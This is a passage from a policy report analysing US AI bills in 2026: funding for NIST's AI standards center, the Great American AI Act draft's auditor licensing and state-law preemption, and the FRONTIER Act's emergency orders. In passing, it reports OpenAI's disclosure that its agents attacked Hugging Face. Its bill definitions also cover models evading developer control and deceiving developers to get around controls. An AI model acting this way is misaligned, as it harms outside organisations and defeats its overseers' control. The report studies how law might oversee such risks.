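The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25. The House Science Committee lists three amendments that members adopted by voice vote, all from Democrats. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for testing AI agents. His text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), describes agents as systems that take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. Foushee added work on explainability and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. George Whitesides of California assigned the center to track trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. He has since become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues.

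Members withdrew four other amendments. One, from Foushee, would have had the center assess AI products for risks to children. It would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of security threats, according to the House Science Committee's copy, though the committee's one-line summary omits this. The center would then have had an explicit duty to examine dangers from a model's own behavior as well as from people attacking or misusing it. Less than a month after Foushee withdrew the amendment, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The director could probably study such behavior anyway under the general duty to measure risks, but the bill doesn't require it.

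The other three withdrawn amendments concerned money and staff. Obernolte offered one to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and another to remove the limit on technical experts. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered one on appropriations and the repayment of loans.

PRIA's record lists seven cosponsors and no vote by the full House. The latest cosponsor, Republican Rick Crawford of Arkansas, joined on July 14. Vedomosti said Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress. That bill's $100 million a year matches the wider draft he published in June with Lori Trahan, not H.R. 9363. H.R. 9363, the narrower bill, would probably be easier to pass in the time left, because nobody on the committee voted against it and it leaves state laws alone.

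### Lieu's version

In April 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had cosponsored H.R. 9497, put much of it into a larger bill, H.R. 8516. Title I of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. It uses CAISI's current name but keeps the older bill's mission, including research on safety. NIST's director or a designee would head the center, and a consortium similar to the one in S. 3952 would support it. Title I authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027 only, and the center would expire after six years. As in H.R. 9497, companies would not have to share any data.

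Unlike H.R. 9363, Lieu's text would require NIST to provide a confidential, anonymous way for staff, researchers and members of the public to report breaches of scientific integrity. This safeguard could matter if officials tried to change the center's findings, as critics fear. The rest of the bill covers subjects as different as deepfakes, whistleblowers and teacher training, which lets other committees claim jurisdiction over it and makes it harder to pass as a whole.

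### From $10 million to $100 million

Congress has given the center $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. The instructions for 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allowed "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have spent less. They also required at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, puts the center's actual resources for 2026 at about $15 million. IFP's figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the center received for 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Lofgren's amendment probably concerned this loan. If the center had to repay all of it from its own budget, it would need a full year's appropriation.

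H.R. 9363 would double the yearly appropriation if Congress provided the full amount the bill authorizes. At the June meeting, Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" for the duties in the bill, Roll Call reported. Babin also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's later progress. Obernolte withdrew his amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need and that the sponsors would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the floor.

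At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, he said the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year." FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, agreed that the center could use more resources. He wanted to recruit experts for "tours of duty," since they could earn much more in the private sector. Lofgren had said at the June meeting that she would have voted for the $100 million.

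The administration has asked for about $8 million more than H.R. 9363 would authorize for the center. NIST told its advisory committee in June that the president's fiscal 2027 budget would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, though IFP puts the request at $27 million. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized, but a House member could object under the chamber's rules unless the House had waived them.

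### What the money would buy

IFP estimated that carrying out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 statement would cost $26 million a year for a "limited" center and $84 million for an "equipped" one. The limited center could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The equipped center could test more often and more thoroughly, help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects, and help run a network through which banks and utilities would share warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

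Most of the money would pay for staff. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then adds 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent of it for computing.

At these ratios, a $20 million budget would provide about $1.4 million for computing, $1.7 million for contracts and $1.5 million for overhead, leaving $15.4 million to pay for 44 people. The table applies the same calculation to the other proposed budgets, so its numbers are rough estimates and not anyone's hiring plan.

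| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Employees | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 62 | $1.9 million |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 220 | $6.8 million |

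The computing figures look low for an office meant to test the most advanced systems. IFP itself points out that finding the limits of what a model can do takes repeated experiments with different tools and setups, and each attempt by an agent at a long task uses more computing power. A developer that volunteers its model may run it on its own machines at no charge, but the center would normally have to pay for the computing to test a Chinese open-weight model.

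IFP acknowledges that its flat salary overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates the cost of senior engineers. Senior engineers are also the hardest to hire. H.R. 9363 would let the center pay its 15 exempt experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, which is about 50 percent more than the top of the ordinary scale. These experts might make up a third of the staff with a budget of $20 million, but they would be about 7 percent with $100 million. Raising the budget without raising the limit of 15 would therefore leave the center hiring most of its engineers at ordinary federal pay, which is probably why Obernolte offered the two amendments together.

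Some of these costs could fall. IFP expects that a test could often run for years before needing a major update, which would free the engineers who built it for other work. Other departments could also share the cost of tests that need expertise in chemical or nuclear weapons. But IFP's estimate is part of an argument for a larger center, and it is based partly on interviews with people at leading evaluation organizations, who tend to value evaluation. The estimate is better evidence that $10 million is too little for the assigned tasks than that $84 million is the right amount.

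### The British budget

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. That is four times the amount in H.R. 9363 and close to IFP's estimate for an equipped center. Technical salaries are generally lower in Britain, so the same sum probably pays for more people there. But CAISI can call on American nuclear weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies whose costs do not appear in its budget.

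IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. This seems too high. Federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so matching an $80 million British institute would take about $320 million, which is still more than three times what Obernolte has asked for. IFP's figure would imply that the British institute's budget is more than $200 million, and IFP may have used a different measure of the institute's funding or of government spending.

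### Where the money could come from

Any increase for the center will have to compete with other NIST programs that face cuts. The president's budget would raise the center's funding while reducing total funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House's spending bill would give those programs slightly less, about $725 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats describe as a cut of $119 million. NIST's leaders could move money to the center without waiting for Congress. IFP recommends this because the leaders have considerable freedom over about 70 percent of the main research account. But the center relies on the same laboratories for measurement expertise and standards work, so some of the money for its growth would come from work that supports it.

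IFP suggests two other sources of funding. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for computers or an initial round of test development, but would be poorly suited to salaries. Congress could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST with money from industry and philanthropies. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects more flexibly than an agency can. If AI developers became major donors, they would be helping to fund the center that tests their models, so it would need strict rules to keep them from influencing its work.

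The annual spending bill remains the most direct route to funding, but it is late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 bills on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its plan for the Commerce, Justice and science agencies totals $81.06 billion, according to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Obernolte's $100 million would be about 0.12 percent of that.

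## The Great American AI Act draft: NIST's center as licenser of auditors

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, 2026, proposes $100 million a year for NIST's center. H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced two weeks later, proposes $20 million a year. The draft covers subjects including fraud and teacher training, but its first title deals with developers of the most powerful models. The center would continue its voluntary work and also take on a supervisory role, licensing private auditors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), that the largest developers would have to hire.

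### The center, its director and its staff

Section 102 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would give the secretary of commerce 60 days from enactment to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then three months to appoint a director. The draft sets no qualifications or fixed term for the director and does not require Senate confirmation.

Unlike H.R. 9363, the draft does not require the center to stay at NIST. It mentions NIST's laboratories only as organizations the center would work with, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office places the center "within the Department of Commerce." The commerce secretary could therefore leave it at NIST or set it up as a separate office.

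The director would have 27 duties, many of which also appear in S. 3952. The director would also evaluate systems from the United States and from "foreign competitors." The draft doesn't define that term, though it does define "foreign adversary," which it never uses. The center's security assessments could therefore cover a French company as well as a Chinese one.

The secretary could hire technical experts at up to the vice president's salary, as in H.R. 9363, but without that bill's limit of 15 experts. The draft would also repeal the limit of 15 that applies to NIST as a whole.

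### What developers would have to do

The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If that revenue was more than $500 million, the company is a "large frontier developer." *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the large frontier developers.

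| The center's work | Must developers take part? | The director's role |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidance and standards | No | Writes guidance and supports standards |
| Model evaluations | No | Tests American and foreign systems |
| Incident reports | Yes, above $50 million in revenue | Reviews every report from a developer |
| Audits, at least every six months | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Licenses the auditors and reviews their findings |

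The first two rows describe work CAISI already does, and the last two would be new. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways. The model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

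Revenue is a convenient test because companies already calculate it, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very powerful model without having to report to the center. The sponsors seem to have noticed this problem. In July, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supported the draft, praised its successor for basing coverage on spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

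Developers would have 15 days to tell the director about a "critical safety incident," such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards or a loss of control over it. Incidents during internal use would count, so the duty would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Trahan's office says this report would go to the center, but the draft sends it to a law enforcement agency, so the center might learn of these incidents up to two weeks after that agency does.

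### Who would license the auditors

Section 112(c) of the draft would require anyone who wants to act as an auditor (IVO) to get a license from the center's director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the same requirement. The director would also write the licensing rules and could suspend or revoke a license. The secretary would write the separate rules on risk plans and incident reports, and would influence licensing indirectly by choosing the director. Press accounts differ on who would oversee the auditors. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) says the Department of Commerce would, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would "certify" them.

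An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods would ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, its expected damage would be $500 million, and on a simple calculation it would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that. The draft does not explain how to put a value on deaths, or whether a very large disaster should count for more than its expected damage. The director would therefore decide much of what counts as safe when judging whether auditors' methods were adequate.

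The director would have to revoke a license if, for example, the auditor's methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This power matters because almost nobody else could punish a careless auditor. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it audited, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An auditor that followed its legal obligations and the director's guidelines would, by definition, not have committed willful misconduct. Auditors would therefore have a strong reason to follow the center's guidance, even though it would remain voluntary for developers.

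The director would have less power over developers. The director could order an extra audit after an incident or a major change to a model, and could refer violations to the U.S. attorney general, who could sue for up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in could receive the audit reports and sue too. But the director could not fine a company or stop it from releasing a model, even if an audit found serious problems.

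### The money and the fees

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 but does not appropriate it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) wrongly describes the money as an appropriation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls the amount "an order of magnitude above" the center's current $15 million, but it is a little under seven times that figure. It is ten times the $10 million that Congress actually set aside for the center in 2026.

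The center could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress. The director would set the fees by regulation, after public comment, at no more than the center's costs. Those costs cover all of the center's duties, not just the audits, so American developers could pay for its studies of Chinese models. If the center recovered $100 million a year equally from the five companies Hendrix lists, each would pay $20 million.

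Compulsory fees could protect the center from low appropriations and late spending bills, but they would also make part of its budget depend on the companies it supervises. This would be less dangerous than relying on donations, because a company could not withhold a fee when it disliked the center's conclusions. Companies could still lobby for lower fees and challenge the fee rule in court.

Section 102, the center's legal basis, would expire three years after enactment, along with the duties on developers and the limits on state laws. The first audits would not be due until a year after enactment, which would leave about two years to show whether the audit system works. An organization considering a license would have to decide whether two years of business justified the cost of hiring staff and developing tests.

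### The three-year block on state laws

Section 121 would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. They could also apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and injured people could still bring product liability claims.

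Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by making their main requirements national. The draft would displace other state laws without creating an equivalent federal duty. These include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the part of its SB 942 that requires larger AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. NIST would write voluntary watermarking standards instead.

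Section 121's block on state laws covers the development of any AI model, while the federal rules meant to replace those laws apply only to frontier developers. The block would also take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their risk plans and hire auditors. During that year, a state might be unable to enforce its own requirement for a risk plan even though no federal requirement had taken effect. The sponsors could close this gap by delaying section 121 until the federal duties begin.

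Congress had already rejected broader attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a tax and spending bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The new draft was narrower, but the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," Hendrix reported. One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had worked with Obernolte on the House AI task force.

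The main objection, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made to Roll Call (2026), is that the draft would turn the current floor of state protections into a federal ceiling, so states could not respond to new harms. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed taking away states' authority, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

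Republicans were divided over the draft. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana backed it because she feared that 50 different sets of rules would help China catch up. The clearest Republican opposition came from the states. On June 16, 98 Republican state legislators joined 104 Democrats and one independent in asking Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the clause would restrict legislators while AI was advancing quickly. Republicans who want less AI regulation may still dislike giving up state power to Washington.

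Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. If Congress did not act in time, the states would regain their powers on the same day the federal audits ended, and developers would lose the single standard that had been the main attraction for the industry.

The dispute is now largely about how strict a federal law would be and whether states could go further. Lieu said in December 2025 that a "reasonable" federal standard could displace state rules, and he is drafting a testing and auditing bill with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will have considerable influence over how the new majority handles Trahan's work.

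### Can a testing partner also supervise the auditors?

As with Cantwell's framework, companies might be warier of lending unreleased models to an office with power over them. Under the draft, the director who runs the voluntary tests could also order an extra audit of a company or refer it to the attorney general. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but worried that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to ArcaMax.

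The sponsors' main protection against this is a clause, like the one in H.R. 9363, that stops governments from using information a company gave the center to regulate that company. Suppose a developer volunteered a model whose safeguards its auditor had approved, and the center found that the model gave useful help with a nerve agent. If the test results counted as the company's information, the director probably could not use them to order another audit. But the director might be able to use them against the auditor's license, since the clause protects only the organization that supplied the information.

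The clause is also too broad. It covers information that an organization gives the center under the center's listed duties, which include receiving audit results, and it protects organizations that evaluate AI as well as those that develop it. Read literally, it could prevent the government from using an IVO's report to enforce the law, which would defeat the purpose of the audits. A court would probably avoid that reading because section 112 expressly provides for enforcement, but the sponsors would still need to clearly distinguish what a company volunteers from what it must hand over.

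A good argument for having one office both license auditors and test models with developers is that people who test frontier models themselves are well placed to judge an auditor's methods, and few other federal employees have that experience. Trahan's office argued for leaving the audits to private organizations because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, later welcomed the same approach in the FRONTIER Act, arguing that licensed auditors could compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a license when an auditor's work failed. Both are reasons for the center not to perform the audits, but they leave open whether the office that licenses the auditors should also be the developers' testing partner.

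If the center's testers and a company's auditor both missed the same dangerous ability, the director would also have to decide whether to revoke the auditor's license for a mistake the center had made too. Separate staffs for testing and licensing would reduce this conflict of interest, though both would still report to the director. The draft limits access to incident reports to employees who need to see them, but it does not otherwise separate testing from licensing.

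One center could probably do both jobs, but only with a firmer separation than the draft provides. The sponsors soon split the draft anyway, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The center's voluntary work is now in H.R. 9363, which went to the Science Committee. The FRONTIER Act, which is mainly before the Energy and Commerce Committee, gives the audits and incident reports to a new under secretary. Obernolte's July announcement gave no reason for choosing a new official, and the change may have as much to do with committee jurisdiction as with any concern about a conflict of interest.

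Dividing the work also has drawbacks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the under secretary's office would have fewer resources than the center would have had under the June draft. The office would also have to find its own experts to judge the auditors.

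## The FRONTIER Act: a new Under Secretary and a power to halt a model

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a dangerous model. The June draft did not include this power. The bill would also move the licensing of auditors from NIST's center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

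### Three tiers of developer

The bill text on Trahan's website defines a "frontier developer" as any organization that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting the organization's affiliates. A developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below.

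| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire an auditor every year; report on internal risks; register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

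The June draft exempted startups with heavy investment but almost no sales. Those startups would now at least have to report incidents. But a developer must pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier, so a company that spent $12 billion on AI and earned $40 million would not have to write a risk plan or hire an auditor. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap.

The bill might cover smaller companies than its sponsors intended. In the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Franklin said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But the count of computing operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning of an existing model. A small firm that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model might therefore be covered, though its duties would be light.

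The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This matters most for the computing threshold, since the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Like the June draft, the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model evades control, gives help with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction beyond what is publicly available, or acts without meaningful human oversight. These unsupervised acts include cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft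 if a person did it.

The words "single incident" could exclude a lot of harm. If an AI agent stole $1 million from each of 2,000 small businesses, the $2 billion in losses would count only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. A fall in a company's share price would not count as property damage.

The definition also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, unless the other source is an AI foundation model. So, as under S. 5616, a developer couldn't excuse its model's dangerous help by arguing that a competitor's model gives similar help.

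### The duties in each tier

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would describe the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments that the developer did under its risk plan. Developers in the lowest tier wouldn't need a risk plan, so their reports might contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

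They would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, compared with 15 days in the June draft. The 72 hours would start when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Incidents include someone stealing or altering a model's weights, a catastrophic risk causing harm, and loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

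A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a risk plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The plan would explain how the company determines that a capability is too dangerous, protects its weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the plan. The auditor would not need a license, but neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

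Large developers would also send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. S. 5616 did not require this, and its ban on a model would not have covered use inside the company.

The bill would also require a large developer to register and pay a fee before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, except that the under secretary would have no power to refuse a registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for operating without registering would be $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and audit rules.

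### How independent verification would work

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its risk plan. The IVO, the licensed auditor that only very large developers must hire, judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The standard, unchanged from the June draft, is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The process has six regular steps.

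1. An organization that wants a license sends the under secretary a plan with its tests, its methods and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access.
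3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
5. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

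If new information shows that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. If the IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The fourth step is the weakest because the bill does not require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. A developer could truthfully reply that it planned to do nothing, and would break the law only if the weakness also violated the minimum rules for risk plans. The under secretary could order another assessment, and the published report might embarrass the developer. But the government would have no general power to make the developer fix a serious weakness that did not yet amount to an imminent catastrophic risk.

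The developer would also choose the IVO, and presumably pay it. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result of the yearly audit, but it sets no such rule for the IVO's work, so the under secretary would have to forbid them in the rules on conflicts of interest. An IVO would have a reason to be strict, because the under secretary must revoke its license if models it approved prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored an adequate recommendation. To protect itself, an IVO might therefore report every weakness it could find, including trivial ones.

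Fathom hopes the bill will create a competitive market of verifiers, but that may be difficult with so few customers. An IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry while earning its verification fees from a few of the industry's largest companies, and losing one client could cost it much of that income. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. The first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any IVO had finished an assessment.

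### The secretary's emergency orders

The secretary of commerce, not the under secretary, would have the power to halt a model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could issue an order even if the under secretary objected. An order could cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. For example, it might let a company continue safety research on a model but forbid it to sell access or to let the model operate other computers.

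The secretary would first have to determine that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model might pose a "present" one even if no disaster were near. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but the bill's definition gives the secretary a good argument against that. The secretary also would not have to weigh the model's benefits, and could halt even a model that an IVO had approved on the ground that its benefits outweighed its risks.

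Each case would begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary found that there was no time. It could then request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but the secretary or someone the secretary chose would also be the judge.

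If the secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the company could ask for a hearing as late as March 11. A decision would then be due by April 10 and the order would lapse on April 15, leaving the secretary five days to replace it with a final order. To issue a final order, the secretary must put a finding and its factual basis in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on current facts.

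A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to handle the case quickly. The burden would then shift to the company, because the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Until a provisional order was followed by a final one, courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional, so a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days might never face ordinary court review. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which would limit the damage from a bad order.

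The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of either kind within three days.

Under the bill, a final order must include a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for judging these risks, and the assessment must use those methods. The secretary has no duty to publish any. This is strange, because a secretary who prepared by publishing methods would have to meet a stricter requirement than one who did not.

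Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation. A person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but probably not someone unconnected to the company who had already downloaded the model's weights.

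These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A later law could give another department the same power only if it referred expressly to this section. This limit addresses a complaint by LawAI, a legal research group, whose commentary on the June draft said that federal action against AI companies under legally doubtful powers, without due process, was a serious problem that Congress should fix. The protection is incomplete because an official could still use other laws by giving a different reason, such as doubts about a supplier's reliability.

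### An office in one line

The bill creates the new office only through a definition in section 2(21), which describes an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary" but does not specify the official's qualifications, term or salary. The text supports the main criticism of the bill, since it has no section establishing an office, authorizes no funding, grants no special authority to hire experts, and does not mention CAISI or NIST.

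The bill includes a fee, but it would not help much. The under secretary must charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registering them. If registration cost $200,000 a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $20,000. The office could not raise the fee to pay for licensing IVOs or reading their reports, which the June draft would have allowed the center to do.

The office could still be legally created and funded despite these omissions. The secretary can already set up offices in the department, and Congress can appropriate money for a statute's duties even if the statute names no sum. But the secretary would have to draw the first staff and money from existing budgets, perhaps for months if the government was running on a continuing resolution. The office would also have to recruit engineers at ordinary federal salaries unless it could use an existing exemption.

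CAISI is the obvious place to find those engineers. The secretary could lend CAISI staff to the under secretary, but the center is small and has lost people, so each transfer would mean fewer model tests. H.R. 9363, the companion bill from the same June draft, would give the center more money but would not require it to help the under secretary.

Letting the secretary choose the under secretary would avoid months of waiting for Senate confirmation. It would also make an official with great influence over the AI industry dependent on one cabinet member. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior officers, and a company might argue that someone who writes binding rules is one of them. The argument is probably weak, because the secretary could dismiss the under secretary at any time.

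Parts of the bill seem hastily drafted. Section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other provisions refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for example, refers to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The letters match the numbers (l is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition), so a court could work out the meaning. The bill also has no budget, which would be harder to fix by interpretation.

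### The 180-day deadlines

According to the section-by-section summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the under secretary would have "narrow" authority to write rules. The bill requires three sets of rules and two confidential reporting channels within 180 days of enactment.

| Due within 180 days | If it is late |
|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for risk plans | Large developers must still publish plans after a year, using the bill's own list of nine topics |
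| Rules for licensing IVOs | Nobody can get a license, so very large developers do not have to hire an IVO |
| Rules on which changes to models and risk plans are significant | Developers must interpret the bill's general definitions themselves |
| Channel for incident reports | Developers have no official way to submit the reports they owe |
| Channel for large developers' risk reports | Developers cannot submit their quarterly summaries as the bill requires |

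The 180-day timetable looks unrealistic. If the secretary appointed someone within 30 days and the public had 60 days to comment on the drafts, 90 days would remain to recruit staff, write three sets of rules, answer the comments and get White House approval. The White House normally reviews important rules twice, before an agency proposes them and before they become final. Each review can take up to 90 days, so two full reviews would take all 180.

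The White House could move much faster if the president wanted the rules, and some would be easier to write than others. The rules on risk plans could largely expand on the bill's nine topics, and those on significant changes could be short. The licensing rules would be the most likely to miss their deadline, because the under secretary would have to decide which methods are adequate for judging whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, and there is no agreed answer to that question.

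This is also the worst deadline to miss. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year of the day the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the rules came out on time and the first license followed three months later, the duty would begin about 21 months after enactment, and the first report might take another six months. If the office never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin. Meanwhile, the bill's limits on state laws, including those on state audits, would apply from the first day.

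### What supporters have said

None of the six sponsors quoted in Obernolte's announcement explained how the office would get its staff or money. They argued for the bill mostly on its design and its chances of passing. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved it since the June draft. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, conceded that it was not perfect but wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress."

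Several outside supporters also backed the bill with reservations. In statements published by Capitol Releases, one wanted the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, and to clarify some of the audit provisions. Another, who had worried about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still hoped for improvements. Keeping state laws in force would answer much of the criticism of the office, because a late federal rule would delay the change from state to federal law instead of leaving a gap between them.

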